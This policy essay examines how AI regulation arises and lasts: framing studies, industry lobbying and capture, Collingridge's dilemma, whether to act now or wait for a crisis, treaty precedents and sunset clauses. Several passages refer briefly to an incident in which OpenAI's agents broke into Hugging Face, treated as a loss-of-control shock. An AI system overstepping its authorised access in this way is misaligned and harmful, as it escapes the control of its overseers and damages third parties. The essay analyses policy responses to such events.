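Ethical concerns seldom led to concrete proposals, though. About 96% of the focusing events in the documents concerned what Schiff calls traditional subjects, such as technical advances or military rivalry. Only 10 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Officials often called for public participation, but most of their specific recommendations named experts from industry or government.

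Schiff counted five of his seven event categories as traditional, including expert warnings, which may inflate the 96% a little. He also did the coding alone, but the imbalance is probably too large for either factor to explain. The documents are good evidence of which arguments agencies were willing to write down, but weaker evidence of which ones persuaded them.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether the public leads Congress on AI. He collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keywords to sort them by *frame*, the aspect of AI they emphasised. He then used one statistical model to test whether attention in one group predicted attention in another during the same week, and a second to look for effects over the following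 weeks.

When public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress tweeted about AI 22% more than their weekly average. The effect of Congress on the public was only about 2%. Results for the three frames were less even:

| Frame | Increase in Congress's tweets | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13% | No |
| International competition | 4% | No |

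Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side. This conclusion is too firm, because members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, and the difference between 20% and 13% could easily be chance. Schiff also accepts that people who use the hashtag are not typical of the public, and one news story could have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. His study is decent evidence that Congress followed online discussion more than it led it, but it doesn't include data on how members voted.

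In Britain, the dominant frame for AI changed within months of ChatGPT's release. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, analysed the ideas behind British policy and found that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, framed as a threat to humanity. AI companies helped supply this frame. Three of their chiefs met Rishi Sunak in May 2023, and the joint statement from the meeting, quoted in Dazed, mentioned risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

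An analysis of ideas can show how a government justified a new policy, but it is less able to show that the framing caused the change, because Sunak may also have wanted a subject on which Britain could lead.

Critics disliked the new frame for opposite reasons. Cheung's *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024) argued that governments should not neglect more mundane harms, such as AI's effects on journalism and public debate. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, two think-tank analysts quoted in ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, thought Britain should have kept to its earlier pro-innovation plan.

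Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, make a broader claim about companies. They treat ChatGPT's release as a focusing event that gave large technology companies more influence in each of Kingdon's streams. A summary by Khanal and colleagues describes how this works:

- In the problem stream, the companies hire leading researchers, fund academic work and run the platforms where people find news.
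- In the policy stream, they offer governments technical solutions that look cheap and easy to adopt.
- In the politics stream, they lobby, finance politicians and exchange staff with government.

DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* quotes the paper's further argument that companies could use generative AI to spot new policy issues early and frame them first. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), the same researchers argue that these companies are a new kind of policy entrepreneur because they work in all the streams and across many policy areas.

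The theory that ChatGPT increased companies' influence on policy is supported by trends such as their rising involvement in AI research and spending on lobbying. These trends show that companies have many ways to influence policy. Proving the theory would require comparing decisions made before and after ChatGPT's release, including decisions the companies lost. Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore that public backlash can still stop companies. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws is an example.

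### Why AI companies ask for regulation

When a company asks for regulation, as OpenAI did in 2023, critics suspect that it wants to help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's view that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". It argues that the risk of capture is greater with AI because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few companies control most of the resources. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) accuses governments of complicity as well.

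Issue One, an advocacy group, found that eight of the largest technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. It also reported that investors including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman put an initial $100 million into Leading the Future, a fund for influencing elections. This spending is evidence that companies want influence, but it doesn't measure how much they get.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, looking for influence in what senators said. Ten of the witnesses represented the technology industry, out of 16 or 21 (the paper gives both totals). Leach found that these ten described AI as hugely beneficial, impossible to stop and important to American values, and that senators repeated all three claims. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example,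 said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

But Blumenthal helped propose a licensing system less than two months later. IBM's witness had asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, while Altman had suggested licensing. Senators seem to have accepted the companies' general outlook, but the companies disagreed with each other about the rules.

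Defenders of company involvement reply that regulators need people who understand the technology. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where regulators depend on companies for specialised information. The regulators' decisions may therefore appear to favour industry even when they are pursuing the public interest. Such regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

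Moss and Carpenter also describe the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more frequencies to broadcasters. The refusal protected existing stations from competition, and scholars had long treated it as regulatory capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

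Some rules that AI companies supported do bind them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it, and now has to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's strictest duties apply only to the largest developers, so it does little to keep out small rivals. But Anthropic was already publishing such plans, so it had to change little, while its competitors had to start publishing theirs. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's stricter bill, a year after Altman had called for licensing. These examples suggest that companies more readily accept rules that require few changes. Moss and Carpenter think that companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they use it to block competitors.

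Groups besides AI companies might try to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and others, who would have their own reasons to influence the regulator.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one theory of regulatory capture, that companies gain control by supplying more technical information than anyone else can. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to help extract and classify the sources cited. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did.

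That is evidence that companies did not overwhelm agencies with citations, but not that they lacked influence. A business can describe tests of its own model without citing anything. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues also studied only what people sent to agencies, so their results can't show whose comments changed a rule.

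Carpenter and Moss (2013) point out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a rule companies like is not proof of regulatory capture, because the public may benefit from it too. Successive drafts would be better evidence. The case for capture would be much stronger if a safety requirement disappeared after private meetings with companies and nobody else had wanted to remove it. Companies would have a stronger defence if independent experts had also found the requirement unworkable. Researchers can compare the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 with any law that Congress passes.

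Researchers could also check companies' technical claims. If a company says a test is impossible, evaluators with access to its models could find out whether that is true. They could compare companies' private lobbying with their public statements too, especially once a general call for regulation has become a bill with penalties.

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing an agency's decisions with what Congress intended when it passed the law. This could reveal whether companies had weakened enforcement. But it would miss any influence they had on the law itself, and in the United States most of the fight over frontier AI has so far been about what the laws should require.

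## Whether to regulate AI in the window, wait, or prepare

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, few people outside AI research had used a large language model, and the bill was poorly suited to regulating them. By August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine the developers of such models, those developers included some of the richest companies in the world. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

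*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Frontier AI fits these assumptions only partly. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, so some knowledge comes early. The developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, even years later, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that was published for anyone to download.

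Decades of experience suggest that the dilemma is real but that governments can often manage it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example, yet regulators have kept its death toll far below what critics expected. There were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. The same article lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers activities with very different risks, so a rule can easily miss its target. Frontier AI partly resembles nuclear power because only a few companies develop it, but it is also weakly defined because people can use it for almost anything.

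Collingridge also proposed a way to handle the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling think most people who cite him ignore it. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, by taking small steps, keeping fixed costs low and leaving several options open. A legislature that follows this advice can act early on a technology it doesn't understand well, if it can find and fix its mistakes quickly.

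### The argument for acting now

The case for acting during a window is that windows are rare and short, AI changes faster than legislatures can respond, and an imperfect law now is better than a good one that may never pass. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, made this case on OpenAI's behalf on September 9, two months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning.

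Nuclear power had three famous accidents in 32 years, which supports the claim that windows are rare. But AI seems to produce shocks more often. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the break-in all came within four years, so an advocate of waiting could expect another chance to regulate fairly soon.

But frequent shocks don't guarantee frequent chances to pass a federal law. In January 2026, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted deadlock before the midterm elections, then a brief window from when the new Congress met until presidential primary campaigns began, around late 2027. He expected the campaigns to close the window because candidates who want to campaign on AI have a reason to block a compromise. He has been right about the deadlock so far, and if he is also right about the primaries, the new Congress will have less than a year to pass a law.

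The claim that AI outpaces legislation is called the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The EU, for example, already had a bill when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the Commission could not fine a developer under the new rules until 44 months later.

The same speed can also make an early law obsolete. A threshold based on the computing power used in training, for instance, will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) warns that early attempts to regulate cyberspace sometimes overreached. The usual answer is to regulate what a model can do instead of how its developer built it. Lehane wants rules of this kind that can change with the technology, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose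 work *Architecture Without an Architect?* reviews, also prefers to focus on capabilities. This works only if some agency can measure the capabilities and has the authority to update the rules. An early law would therefore have to create a fairly powerful regulator, the part opponents are most likely to resist.

Lehane's third claim is that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". The danger is that an imperfect law stays in place. The 2005 fracking exemption is still in force because the industry that grew up under it defends it. A weak AI law that overrode state laws would attract similar defenders.

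An imperfect first step turned out better in California, which passed SB 53, a modest transparency law, in 2025 and added a system for outside assessments of AI models a year later. Lehane's claim is therefore more convincing for laws that leave room for stricter ones than for laws that pre-empt them.

OpenAI has an interest in a national law, which would also bind its competitors and might spare it from dealing with 50 state legislatures. But Lehane also wrote that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before, because of a "recent jump in capabilities". If that is the real reason, it supports waiting, because OpenAI changed its position in response to better evidence after earlier arguments had failed to persuade it.

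### Leicht's argument for waiting

In December 2024, Anton Leicht argued that AI safety campaigners had tried to get too much from the policy window that ChatGPT opened. His argument has four premises, and events since then support some much better than others.

**The harms were not yet visible.** Leicht accepted that the evidence for the risks was strong, but campaigners were asking for laws against things that AI could not yet do, such as carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping its users' control. One could object that preventing a catastrophe always means acting before it happens. Leicht replied that officials remember frightening scenarios even when campaigners word them carefully, and that campaigners lose credibility when the scenarios don't come true. He thought this had already happened with biological weapons, after tests suggested that the models of the time gave limited help.

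He was right that smaller harms would probably come first and draw attention to the larger risks, as the break-in did. The evidence of lost credibility is much weaker. In 2026, senators from both parties took the warnings seriously enough to negotiate over a safety bill. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but he might well have said so even if nobody had campaigned in 2023.

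The evidence mostly contradicts Leicht's premise that safety laws are unpopular because their burdens come before their benefits. Companies have to deal with the paperwork at once, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Yet most Americans thought in 2026 that AI was moving too fast, and the Senate had voted almost unanimously against blocking state AI laws. The EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI fits the premise better, but its rules for the most powerful models, where the benefits of regulation are most distant, took effect on time.

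**Early fights organise the opposition.** Leicht noticed that critics of SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, kept opposing it even after its sponsor made concessions. He predicted they would be more effective next time because they already knew each other and had their arguments ready. This is his best-supported premise, because AI investors have since set up a large election fund and the industry's allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to pre-empt state laws.

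It's less clear that the early campaigns caused this. An industry with so much money at stake would surely have organised eventually. Its opposition wasn't fixed either, since Lehane lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported. Both were milder than SB 1047, so that bill's defeat may even have helped by showing legislators what companies would accept.

**Building institutions is easier than regulating and achieves much of the same.** Leicht thought campaigners should have used the window to fund and protect the AI safety institutes. Few people objected to the institutes, which could build expertise and trust before the next window. The British and American institutes both survived a change of government, and Congress is considering giving the American one much more power.

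The objection is that an institute may survive because it can't force anyone to do anything. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on preparing for AI crises, notes that the Trump administration narrowed the American institute's mission and that other advisory bodies went dormant or were dissolved. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models also rules out mandatory licensing, according to FAS's *Emerging Technology*. Leicht could reply that nobody could have preserved more than expertise through those years. Biden's executive order had more ambitious provisions, and Trump revoked it seven weeks after Leicht warned that it was in danger.

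Leicht admitted that his argument depends on AI becoming dangerous gradually. If the first serious accident is a catastrophe, there will be no later window worth waiting for. He also accepted that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

### The case against relying on wake-up calls

Waiting makes sense only if another shock comes in time and draws attention to the right problem. In a later essay, *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gave several reasons to doubt that this will happen.

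A shock that prompts regulation before serious harm occurs may never come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first people to get past them may be determined groups who do enormous damage. Near misses rarely make headlines. Job losses may be so gradual that no single month looks like a crisis, even if the total is huge.

The public may also fail to connect a disaster with AI. After a cyberattack, people first see that the power is off or that hospital computers have stopped working. Investigators may need months to find that the attackers used AI, and by then legislators may have passed a cybersecurity law that doesn't address it. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to invest in quickly identifying AI's role in a disaster.

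Or the shock may concern a different problem, such as a fake video that causes a stock market panic. Legislators would then turn to other experts and write rules about fake videos. Leicht expects the first big shock to matter most, because afterwards politicians will have taken positions and laws will be in place. He compares a badly aimed response to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

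The Hugging Face break-in was a partial test of these worries. It avoided most of the problems on Leicht's list because it wasn't a catastrophe, its connection to AI was obvious, and it concerned the loss of control that safety campaigners had warned about. But it hardly changed what Americans called the country's most important problem, so it seems to have alarmed officials much more than voters. The bills that followed were stronger than those of 2023, which counts against the idea that only the first shock matters, though Congress has yet to pass any of them.

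### A worked example

If supporters of regulation want a law that passes and also fits the risks that later appear, the choice between acting now and waiting depends on how likely a second shock is.

A law proposed now has a 0.4 chance of passing and, if it passes, a 0.5 chance of fitting. The chance of a good law is:

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

After a second shock, legislators would know more and feel more pressure, so a law would have a 0.7 chance of passing and a 0.8 chance of fitting. If q is the chance that a second shock comes in time, waiting produces a good law with probability:

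q × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56q

Waiting is better if 0.56q is greater than 0.20, which means that q must exceed about 0.36.

This calculation assumes that supporters who act now get only one attempt. In practice they could try again after a second shock, although their opponents would be better organised. Suppose that this lowers the chance of passage from 0.7 to 0.5. A second attempt would then produce a good law with probability q × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40q. Supporters would need it in the 80% of cases where the early attempt didn't produce a good law, so acting now gives:

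0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40q = 0.20 + 0.32q

Waiting is now better only if 0.56q is greater than 0.20 + 0.32q, so q must exceed 0.83.

That figure assumes that legislators would replace an early law that turned out to fit badly. If they would leave it alone, supporters would get a second attempt only in the 60% of cases where nothing passed at first:

| What happens after an early attempt | Chance of a good law if supporters act now | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
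| --- | --- | --- |
| No second attempt | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Second attempt only if no law passed | 0.20 + 0.24q | 0.63 |
| Second attempt after no law or a bad one | 0.20 + 0.32q | 0.83 |

The result depends heavily on how much an early attempt hurts a later one. In the last row, if the early attempt lowered the later chance of passage only to 0.6, acting now would be better even if a second shock were certain. If it lowered the chance to 0.3, the threshold would fall to 0.54. Leicht's premise about organised opponents therefore matters more to the case for waiting than his premise about popularity, and it also has the best evidence. But nobody has measured the size of the effect.

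The example leaves out the harm AI might do before the second shock and the harm done by the shock itself. A good early law protects people for longer. If that makes it worth one and a half times as much as a good later one, the threshold in the first row rises from 0.36 to 0.54. The example also treats a badly fitting law as worthless, when it might do some good or pre-empt something better. And it assumes that a second shock would improve the law, but a shock about fake videos could make the law fit frontier AI worse.

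A second shock came roughly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That doesn't prove that q was high in 2023, since unlikely events sometimes happen. It also doesn't show whether 0.7 is a realistic chance of passage after a shock.

### Drafting before the crisis

Preparation could improve the odds for supporters whether they act now or wait. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, recommend that governments prepare for an AI crisis in these ways:

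- Governments would draft treaties in advance. They would agree on the scope, the main duties and how to monitor them, and leave other parts as modules to choose from once they knew what had happened. They would also agree on "red lines", limits whose breach would activate a response, such as sharing reports about AI-designed biological weapons.
- Each country would give itself emergency powers that begin automatically under conditions defined beforehand. Officials could demand data from a company quickly or restrict its operations for a time, subject to review by the courts.
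- AI safety institutes would get a formal role and money for responding to crises, and allied institutes would form joint teams of experts.
- Developers would build in ways to shut their models down.

The argument assumes that a binding global agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible for now, because the United States does not want to constrain its own companies and China will not let outsiders inspect its models. The assumption seems right about treaties, but it doesn't apply to national laws, since the EU and China have passed binding rules of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governments can cooperate on narrow subjects.

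They also argue that a crisis could overcome this resistance. Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which hurt all the major economies at once and led to stricter international standards for banks. COVID-19 is their counterexample, because governments blamed each other and competed for vaccines. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce cooperation if it harms all the major powers and has a clear cause. An AI accident in one country might not lead to cooperation, since that country's rivals could see an advantage in it.

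The remaining premise is that governments in a hurry use whatever is ready. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* gives three American examples:

| Crisis | What existed before it | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Surveillance proposals | PATRIOT Act, within seven weeks |
| Bank failures, September 2008 | A Treasury plan from that spring | $700 billion bank rescue, within weeks |
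| SolarWinds hack, December 2020 | A commission's report from nine months earlier | Cyber incident reporting law, 15 months later |

The essay overstates how ready the bank rescue was. It dates the Treasury's three-page proposal to months before the crisis, but officials wrote the proposal in September, and the earlier document was a longer memo. Congress then expanded the proposal into a much longer law. Still, the memo had given officials a set of options, so the example roughly fits the essay's premise.

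But a proposal that is ready isn't necessarily good. Critics of the PATRIOT Act think the September 11 attacks let officials obtain surveillance powers that Congress would otherwise have refused. AI companies can prepare too, and according to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, they are far ahead of safety campaigners, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. One reply is that this makes preparation more urgent for everyone else. It is also a reason to publish drafts early, so that critics can find the faults before legislators are in a hurry.

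Wilkinson and colleagues' draft treaties may save less time than they seem to. To make agreement easier, governments would put off deciding how to enforce a treaty, who pays for it and how much sovereignty each country gives up, which are the questions they argue about most.

A government could also abuse the emergency powers by inventing an emergency or refusing to end one. The paper proposes defining the triggers and limits in advance and having courts enforce them. That is probably safer than letting a frightened government write its own powers during a crisis. But a trigger precise enough to prevent abuse might not cover an accident nobody had imagined.

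Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best", since they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

### When shocks lead to treaties

Past shocks suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an established body with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use. Three cases show how they combine:

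| Condition | Chernobyl | Antarctic ozone hole | COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established body | International Atomic Energy Agency | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization, with weak powers |
| Clear cause | Yes | Not fully | Origin disputed |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned interests | Yes, on sharing information | Mostly | No |
| Ready solution | Voluntary guidelines | A framework treaty | Existing health regulations |
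| Result | Two treaties in 5 months | Treaty in 28 months | Treaty in over 5 years, without the United States |

The conditions are plausible, but they come from a few famous cases and overlap. For example, governments' interests are more likely to align when the harm crosses borders and a cheap solution exists. Everyone knew whose agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, but that was the only one of the five conditions it clearly met. Legislators had draft laws ready, but there was no draft treaty and no body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

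### The ozone treaty as a test

The ozone treaty is the most successful case of preparation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed this for years. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts CFCs among the hardest kinds of problem to regulate, because scientists had discovered a new harm from an established product.

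In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The ozone hole surely added urgency, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. Governments at the Vienna meeting asked for further talks and planned to adopt a protocol in 1987 if possible, before anyone had published the discovery of the hole. The case is therefore strong evidence that preparation works, but weaker evidence that a treaty needs a shock. Governments also signed the protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, which shows that they don't always need a fully established cause to act.

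The Montreal Protocol was a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma because governments could correct it. They started with partial cuts and agreed to review the science regularly. In 1990 they decided to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Supporters of an early, imperfect AI law can cite this history as easily as supporters of preparation can.

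Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol as a model for their draft treaties. The amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Governments had been discussing drafts since 2009, so they could move quickly when the politics changed. This is good evidence that a draft can remain useful for years. But no sudden disaster preceded the amendment, so it isn't evidence of how well a draft treaty would work in a crisis.

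Like CFCs, most frontier AI is made by a small number of companies, which helps regulators. But CFC manufacturers could hope to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest of them, supported international limits in 1986, while it was looking for replacements. An AI company could adapt to rules on testing and security in much the same way. It would find a limit on its models' capabilities much harder to accept, because it has no substitute to sell.

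## What makes a measure last after attention fades

The Montreal Protocol still limits ozone-destroying gases almost 40 years after governments agreed on it, while President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. A measure can also remain legally valid but stop having any effect, so assessing its durability means checking whether it is still in force, funded and enforced.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, shows why enforcement should be assessed separately from funding. The Federal Reserve funds the bureau, so Congress cannot cut off its money through the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. Yet in February 2025, a new acting director told the staff to stop most of their work. Funding can also outlast legal authority, as Congress often renews it after the laws authorising a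 programme have lapsed, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs*.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI are law, but most companies don't have to follow them yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. The Council gave final approval in late June, about five weeks before the rules were due to apply, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU only bought itself time. She thinks the rules demand too much, and the delay gives critics like her another chance to get them changed.

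### How easily each legal form comes undone

| Form | How it ends | What slows this down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pledge | The company changes its policy | Bad publicity |
| Executive order | A president signs another order | Effects that a signature can't reverse |
| Agency rule | The agency writes a new rule | Public comment, a duty to give reasons, lawsuits |
| Statute | The legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down | In the US, both chambers and usually the president must agree to a repeal |
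| Treaty | A country gives notice and leaves | The notice period and other members' reactions |

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with a signature, but his first administration took 11 months to repeal the federal fracking rule.

Executive orders last longer than commonly assumed. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) found that about 75% of the orders they studied, issued between 1937 and 2021, had never been revoked. Orders that moved or committed government property or staff were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked. President Biden paused work on Trump's border wall, for example, but miles of it still stand.

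The 75% figure somewhat overstates how durable executive orders are, because many that no longer matter are never revoked. Revocation also doesn't always mean a policy was defeated. A single order that President Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in an earlier version of the data, and most of the orders it cancelled were already obsolete.

Countries rarely leave treaties. Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022), in *La dénonciation des traités*, cites a count of 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. A different count, of unilateral withdrawals up to 2010, is 572. Both are small next to the more than 74,000 ratifications between 1945 and 2010. But countries tend to avoid treaties they expect to be burdensome, and leaving a treaty can be easier than repealing a statute. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, six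 months after President Bush gave notice, without a vote in Congress.

### What happens to laws after they pass

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed reforms in six areas, including taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that these reforms served the general public, lacked powerful supporters and often had powerful opponents. AI safety laws are in much the same position.

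Patashnik found that reforms last when they break up the old arrangements and create groups with a stake in the new ones. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines spent heavily on networks designed for the new system. In 1996 Congress loosened the link between farm subsidies and crop prices, but the farm lobby and the agriculture committees kept their power. Prices then fell, and in 2002 Congress brought back price-linked payments.

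In the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik summarises a study of federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4–5% chance of being substantially changed or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended. At those rates, 34–40% of programmes would be substantially changed or ended within a decade. About 15% ended within 20 years, but programmes that survived their first decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

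Research findings seem to conflict on whether broad support helps a law last. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that one party passed alone. But Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by unified ones. According to a report on their later project in the grants database Grantome, Congress also amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government.

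The findings probably differ because Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments, while Ragusa and Birkhead studied repeals. A compromise leaves many legislators wanting to change part of a law but few wanting to repeal all of it. A bipartisan AI law would therefore probably be less likely to be repealed but more likely to be amended. Amendments can also strengthen a law, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

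The strongest evidence that passing a measure matters in the long run comes from American state referendums. Freitas-Groff, in *How long do policy changes matter?*, tracked more than 800 policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Policies that narrowly passed should be similar on average to those that narrowly failed, so later differences are probably due to the result of the vote. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed.

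Freitas-Groff argues that measures last because salience falls after the vote and few people try to reopen the question. Fading attention would then protect measures that had already passed, while making new ones harder to pass. He found no evidence that passing a policy builds support for it, which fits poorly with Patashnik's theory. But a typical state referendum may have fewer determined opponents than the reforms Patashnik studied, so supporters may matter more for those reforms.

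The referendum results are probably too optimistic for frontier AI. Policies persisted less if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the vote. AI companies also have too much money at stake to forget about a law that limits them. And the study tested only whether some version of a policy was in place and did not measure its funding or enforcement.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

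A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must then win a second vote to keep the law, whereas normally opponents must win a vote to repeal it. In return, the legislature gets a chance to learn before it commits itself. The legal scholar Gersen studied the laws passed after September 11 as examples of temporary legislation to deal with newly recognised risks. The cloning commission recommended a sunset clause for the same reason.

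Expiry clauses didn't increase overall support for proposed health laws in an experiment reported in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022), though many people expect them to make laws easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to each read a proposed law that had no expiry date, a fixed one, or an expiry that depended on the results of an evaluation. Expiry clauses made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but conservatives were no more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators might respond differently from ordinary adults, and Underhill and Ayres cite an earlier study that found bills with expiry clauses more likely to pass.

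Whether a law outlasts its expiry date depends heavily on which groups have organised by then. Congress set the 2017 cuts in individual income tax to expire at the end of 2025, which lowered the tax law's projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. It later made most of those cuts permanent. It also made permanent 14 of the 16 PATRIOT Act surveillance powers that had been due to expire, but it let the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. Patashnik therefore advises giving short expiry dates to programmes that will quickly win strong supporters, such as dental care for the elderly, and making others as permanent as possible. By this reasoning, an expiry date is a poor choice for an AI safety law, because the law's benefits are spread across the public while its costs fall on a few companies.

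A scheduled review is safer for a law's supporters than an expiry clause because the law continues even if the legislature does nothing, but this also makes the review easier to ignore. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators don't have to act on them. Reviews also take time. In 1976 Colorado became the first state to use expiry clauses, and many others followed, but the Mercatus Center quotes a political scientist who thought the federal government was too large and complex to use them widely.

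### Thresholds, triggers, money and staff

Legislatures can let a regulator update technical thresholds. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this power over its computing threshold for the most powerful models. The Commission can change the threshold much faster than legislators could pass a new law, although the Parliament and the Council can block its changes. In the United States, Congress would have to grant this power explicitly, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The risk is that a regulator can loosen a threshold as easily as tighten it.

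A rule can also impose a duty only once a defined capability or incident appears. This should reduce opposition, since a company that says its models can't carry out cyberattacks has little reason to oppose a rule that applies only if they can. It also avoids burdening companies before there is evidence of the danger.

But a rule that has not yet been triggered has few defenders. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided for a board that would propose savings in Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, if spending was projected to grow faster than a set rate. The proposals would have taken effect unless Congress replaced them. Projected growth never reached the trigger, no president appointed any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. Scheffler (2024) lists several parts of the act that disappeared, some before they took effect, and blames this partly on trade-offs between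 getting a law passed and making it last. An AI rule with a trigger would be safer from repeal if it came with duties that start at once, such as reporting, and with staff who use the results.

Multi-year funding protects a regulator from a single hostile budget and lets it hire people for longer projects. It also makes a wasteful regulator harder to correct. Fees can provide steady money too, but then the regulator depends on the companies it oversees.

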